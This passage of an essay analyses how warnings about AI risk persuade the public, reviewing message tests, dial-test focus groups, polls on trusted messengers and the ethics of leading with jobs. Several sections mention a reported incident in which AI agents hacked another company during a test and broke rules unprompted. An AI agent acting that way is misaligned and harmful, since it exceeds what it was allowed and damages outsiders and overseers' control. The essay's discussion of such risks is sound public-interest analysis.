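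Outside experiments, people hear a warning more than once. Someone who read about Amodei's essay in September 2026 probably also heard about the "hoax" posts, the Accord and the election ads within two months. Repetition could make a warning's effect last longer, or rival messages could end it sooner. Nobody seems to have followed people for weeks to find out which happens with warnings about AI.

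A researcher who ran such an experiment now would have trouble finding a proper control group. Hoes, Gilardi and Palm ran theirs in the first half of 2024, when much of what their participants read would have been new to them. By late September 2026, most Americans said they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. People in a control group would therefore have heard the warning already, and the experiment would find a small effect even if the warning had worked very well the first time. Many of them could also shift their views only slightly, since most adults in the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported already thought AI was developing too fast.

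## Which messages and messengers do best

Most of the experiments compared a warning with no warning, but campaigners have to decide which warning to use and who should deliver it. Two recent studies are relevant to that decision, and their results seem at first to support opposite conclusions about whether to mention catastrophe.

### Eighteen messages about AI

The Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues published the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

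Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second-to-last in most demographic groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. According to the paper's abstract, however, it was the weakest theme in every group. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a climate communicator, repeats the abstract's claim.

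The team used MaxDiff, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst item from small sets. Each person saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen. There were 18 messages, so each person saw each one about 3.3 times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. Here are two invented results:

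| Message | Appearances | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 3,540 | 1,239 | 531 | +20% |
| AI could end humanity | 3,540 | 708 | 1,239 | −15% |

If people picked at random, each message would get about 885 picks of each kind and score zero. If every choice were independent, chance would rarely move a score by more than 2 or 3 points. The true margin of error is probably wider, because each person makes 15 of the choices.

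MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate messages from 1 to 5, since many would give nearly everything a 4 or 5. But its scores are only relative. Someone who would sign a petition over all four messages on the screen still has to call one the worst, so a theme can rank last and still worry most people. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 84% of likely voters said Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed.

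A ranking also doesn't show that a message changes anyone's mind. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes an informal poll in which people estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. One argument was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. With about 45 people per argument, the exact ranks are mostly noise. Still, how compelling people find an argument is clearly different from how much it changes their minds, and MaxDiff measures something closer to the first.

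The Seismic test didn't track whether people signed anything or wrote to anyone, either. The team's focus groups also raise doubts about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children may therefore be the safer choice for a campaign. The three that Seismic tested had the most consistent scores, and focus group participants repeatedly mentioned the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

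Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average considerably, and without it the theme would have averaged zero. Better writing might also have raised the average for existential risk, though the team found that theme generally mattered more than style.

### Why extinction may have done badly

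Trippenbach and his colleagues offer three psychological explanations. They admit they inferred all three from research on other subjects, and the message test wasn't designed to tell them apart.

One possible explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defend their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever disturbed it. The Seismic data fit this rather badly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which presumably also remind people of death, did better than messages about inequality or mental health.

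The team also blames people's poor intuition for exponential growth. If AI's capabilities doubled every three months, for example, they would grow 16-fold in a year and 256-fold in two, and most people would guess far less. People who make this mistake will think superintelligence is much further away than Amodei does. This explanation could be true, but the test provides no evidence for or against it. To find out, a researcher would have to explain compound growth to a random half of the participants and see whether they then took the warning more seriously.

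The third explanation is that people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. It has the most support, since the themes of jobs and children did best. But people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to both themes, and many of them are retired with no children at home. They may be thinking of their children's jobs and their grandchildren's use of chatbots, in which case the explanation has to include connections to family members' lives.

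A simpler possibility is that people don't believe the warning. Few Americans in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey thought extinction by AI was even moderately likely within ten years. If so, the warning would persuade fewer people than a more plausible message, however they feel about death.

### Searches and audiences

The Seismic team supports its case with Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but were rare even then. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news of Adam Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero for years, rose with them.

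The team takes this as a sign that personal tragedies make people want rules. That is plausible, but the search terms aren't equally natural things to type. Someone looking for the story of a teenager's death might well type "AI suicide", while someone afraid of superintelligence is more likely to type "will AI kill us" than "AI extinction". The team calls the search data limited, and the data end a year before Amodei's first pacing essay.

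To find out whom campaigners should address, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. For each of 15 pairs of opposed statements, respondents indicated where they stood between the two. Analysts combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller set of scores, then grouped people with similar scores into 20 segments using a statistical model. People in five of these segments had particular worries about AI and tended to take civic action, and the paper concentrates on two of the five.

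"Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job, so a message about work is an obvious choice for them.

The team's advice fits the "World Guardians" less well. They are richer, somewhat older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs, so a campaign warning that AI will take their jobs might easily bore them. They worry more about the wider world, including AI's role in decisions about war (57%) and politics (54%).

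### Warnings before and after an example

The second study, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), tested whole scripts instead of single sentences, in two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which lines they respond to well or badly.

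Engagious's first script, in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents had hacked another company during a test. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives now found catastrophic risk plausible.

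Engagious recommends making the case in this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause catastrophes or control others, and AI itself threatening people.
4. Government action: six specific measures, including federal testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

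Starting with complaints that listeners already share builds credibility for a later claim they might otherwise reject. Engagious had expected this part to work, but not that the message would need a real example in the middle.

Smaller changes in wording also mattered. The claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly, because participants who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. "AI is dehumanizing" did better. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted particular rules, while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men feared that China would face no limits if the US restrained itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which Amodei also wants.

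The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants mentioned *2001*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek* in response, but apparently didn't dismiss the warning. Raising the comparison first may have stopped listeners from using it as an objection.

An optimistic script did poorly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would solve the energy problems it creates. They also didn't see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. However, Engagious says this script contained many weak arguments, so the result may show only that people dislike exaggerated optimism.

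The finding about the incident is plausible but far from proven, because the "sizable persuasive effect" that Engagious reports is an experienced observer's impression rather than a measurement. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part and didn't randomly assign them to the two scripts. It also changed several things between rounds, including the line about dehumanization and the remarks on science fiction, and news about the incident was spreading at the time. Any of these could have made the second audience more receptive. Focus group participants also hear each other's reactions, so one horrified person can affect the rest.

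None of the six measures would require companies to develop AI more slowly, and in the first round people supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a campaigner who wants testing and incident reports may not need the frightening part of the script. A campaigner who wants a slowdown probably does, since worries about privacy or data centers are a weak reason to delay the next model, but Engagious didn't test whether the script would persuade people to support one.

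### Can both studies be right?

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Nine months before the incident, Seismic showed people a bare message about existential risk on a screen, where it competed with messages about more familiar problems. Engagious first raised complaints people already had, then described a real event, and then introduced the same danger. Seismic even predicts something like this result, arguing that people judge how likely a thing is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic). In October 2025, people could think of hardly any examples of AI agents running out of control, except from films.

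The most likely explanation is that existential risk fails to persuade as an abstraction and does better after an example. But a longer script could also have worked just because of its length. Nate Soares's talk at Harvard raised newcomers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Kestin and Soares found that the audience also became more confident in its answers, including people whose estimates hadn't changed, an effect that a single sentence is unlikely to have.

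Researchers could separate these explanations fairly cheaply with an experiment using four scripts of equal length. Two would begin with present harms and two would not, and within each pair one would cite the executives' warnings and the other the incident. If researchers randomly assigned 4,000 people to the scripts, each comparison would be between two groups of 2,000, with a margin of error of about 3 points. They could then ask participants about slowing AI and offer them a real petition to sign.

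The incident shows that AI agents can break rules and attack outsiders without being told to, but it doesn't show that they could kill everyone, so listeners still need a separate argument for that claim.

### Who should deliver the warning

Company heads have trouble persuading people, whether they call for regulation or offer reassurance. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), only 9% thought AI companies proposed regulation out of a genuine wish to protect the public, while 43% thought they did so mainly for their own benefit. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 67% distrusted government and industry leaders who said AI wouldn't cause widespread job losses.

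Scientists look like more promising messengers. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources people trusted on AI safety included researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists, though one in five trusted nobody. People who knew least about AI relied more on AI companies. However, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, even though AI itself wasn't a polarized issue.

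People who tell pollsters they trust scientists aren't necessarily persuaded by them. In an experiment on AI and the environment, Brodeur and colleagues tested whether a scientist would change people's views more than a journalist, and found almost no difference. A negative text lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger clearly affected only interest in an AI-enabled fridge. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the authority of science. The experiment doesn't show how a scientist would compare with a chief executive or a bishop.

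In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven at raising estimates of the danger. A reader commenting on the post offered a good explanation. The argument suggested that experts put the risk at about 5%, but participants' average estimate was 24% before they read anything. Anyone who started at 24% and respected the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. Campaigners who quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% could have the same effect on listeners who are already more worried than he is.

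A politician's name can reduce support for a proposal. Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told a random half of them that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, a gap close to what chance could produce in a sample this size. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%, which is more likely to be a real effect.

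The closest thing to a test of clergy as messengers is *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). It showed voters statements by five public figures, including a clergyman, without saying who had made them, so it did not measure whether knowing that a clergyman was speaking changed voters' responses. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

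| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Main point | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI need moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape and help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

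The Pope's statement may have won because it is hard to disagree with. Few people want engineers to have less moral discernment, and even a company opposed to any slowdown could endorse it. Altman's statement is more informative, since only 18% disagreed with it, compared with 31% for Andreessen's. Many voters seem to accept optimism about science when nobody calls it a duty, which supports the suspicion that the promises in the optimistic dial-test script were too big.

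Toscano and Stone's design could test whether the messenger matters if a random half of the voters saw the names. The Pope's name might raise his 60% among Catholics and lower it among other voters. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied both the content and the source of messages, but the messages were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about losing control of AI from a scientist, a company head, a priest and a politician. The dial tests can't separate the messenger's effect from the argument's, because Engagious removed the executives and their argument together.

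The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were already recruiting online content creators to warn their followers about AI. *Messages, frames and messengers* argues for training people whom skeptical adults already trust, such as doctors and religious leaders, as the British charity Climate Outreach does for climate change. It predicts only modest shifts in opinion.

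Modest shifts might still be worthwhile if these messengers reach people who would never read an essay by Amodei. The newsletter Weekend Reading complains that message tests can't show which messages would get noticed amid everything else in politics. This is a reasonable complaint, because a survey pays people to read every message, whereas a popular YouTuber has to get them to watch. A messenger who doesn't make an argument more persuasive could therefore still help it a great deal by getting people to listen.

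### Leading with jobs when the fear is extinction

Suppose a campaigner is very worried about superintelligence but, after reading the Seismic study, makes all her advertisements about jobs. Whether this is honest depends partly on what she does next.

Trippenbach and his colleagues openly propose that campaigners mobilize people over harms they already care about, then turn that pressure into rules that also protect against catastrophe. A scandal about chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would be useful against more dangerous models. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

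Campaigners who worry about extinction but talk to voters about jobs and children have a decent moral defense. Those complaints are real, and voters can share a campaigner's goal without sharing all of the campaigner's reasons. Politicians often build coalitions this way. On this view, it is self-indulgent to insist on talking about extinction to people who are worried about rent. AI is also far down most people's list of concerns. Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, although no other issue had risen as much over the previous year.

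The objection is that people may be agreeing to something they haven't heard about. A father who signs a petition to protect his daughter from a chatbot hasn't endorsed a decade-long delay to medical AI, and he might be angry to learn that the organizers wanted one. Such a campaign would also conflict with the argument that AI companies never asked for the public's consent. If a journalist exposed the real motive, the organizers could lose the credibility they need for the warning they care about most.

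The plan could also fail to slow AI development, because companies can settle many of these complaints without slowing down. Seismic concedes that campaigns may get no further than measures such as age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without reducing the larger danger. A campaigner who never mentions that danger can't easily explain why age limits aren't enough.

Message testing also tempts people to say things because they are persuasive. Blue Rose, a Democratic research firm, analyzed experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that economic populism about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its example script begins with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. That would mean losing about 120 million American jobs, or 2 million a month, which is roughly 400 times the rate of layoffs that companies have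 so far attributed to AI.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, accused Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". The charge is fair as far as that sentence goes. ITIF accepts that people's economic anxieties are real, but they are also easy to inflate. In one Blue Rose Research survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about a job loss for any reason.

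Hiding one's main reason falls somewhere between ordinary persuasion, such as choosing which true point to make first, and lying, such as inventing a statistic. Reasonable people will disagree about whether it is acceptable. The order that Engagious recommends avoids most of this problem, because the speaker starts with jobs and children but raises catastrophe before asking for anything. Listeners can then reject the argument about catastrophe and still accept the rest. A thirty-second advertisement has room for only one of these subjects, though, so a campaigner who picks jobs would have to put her larger fear on the website, where few people will read it.
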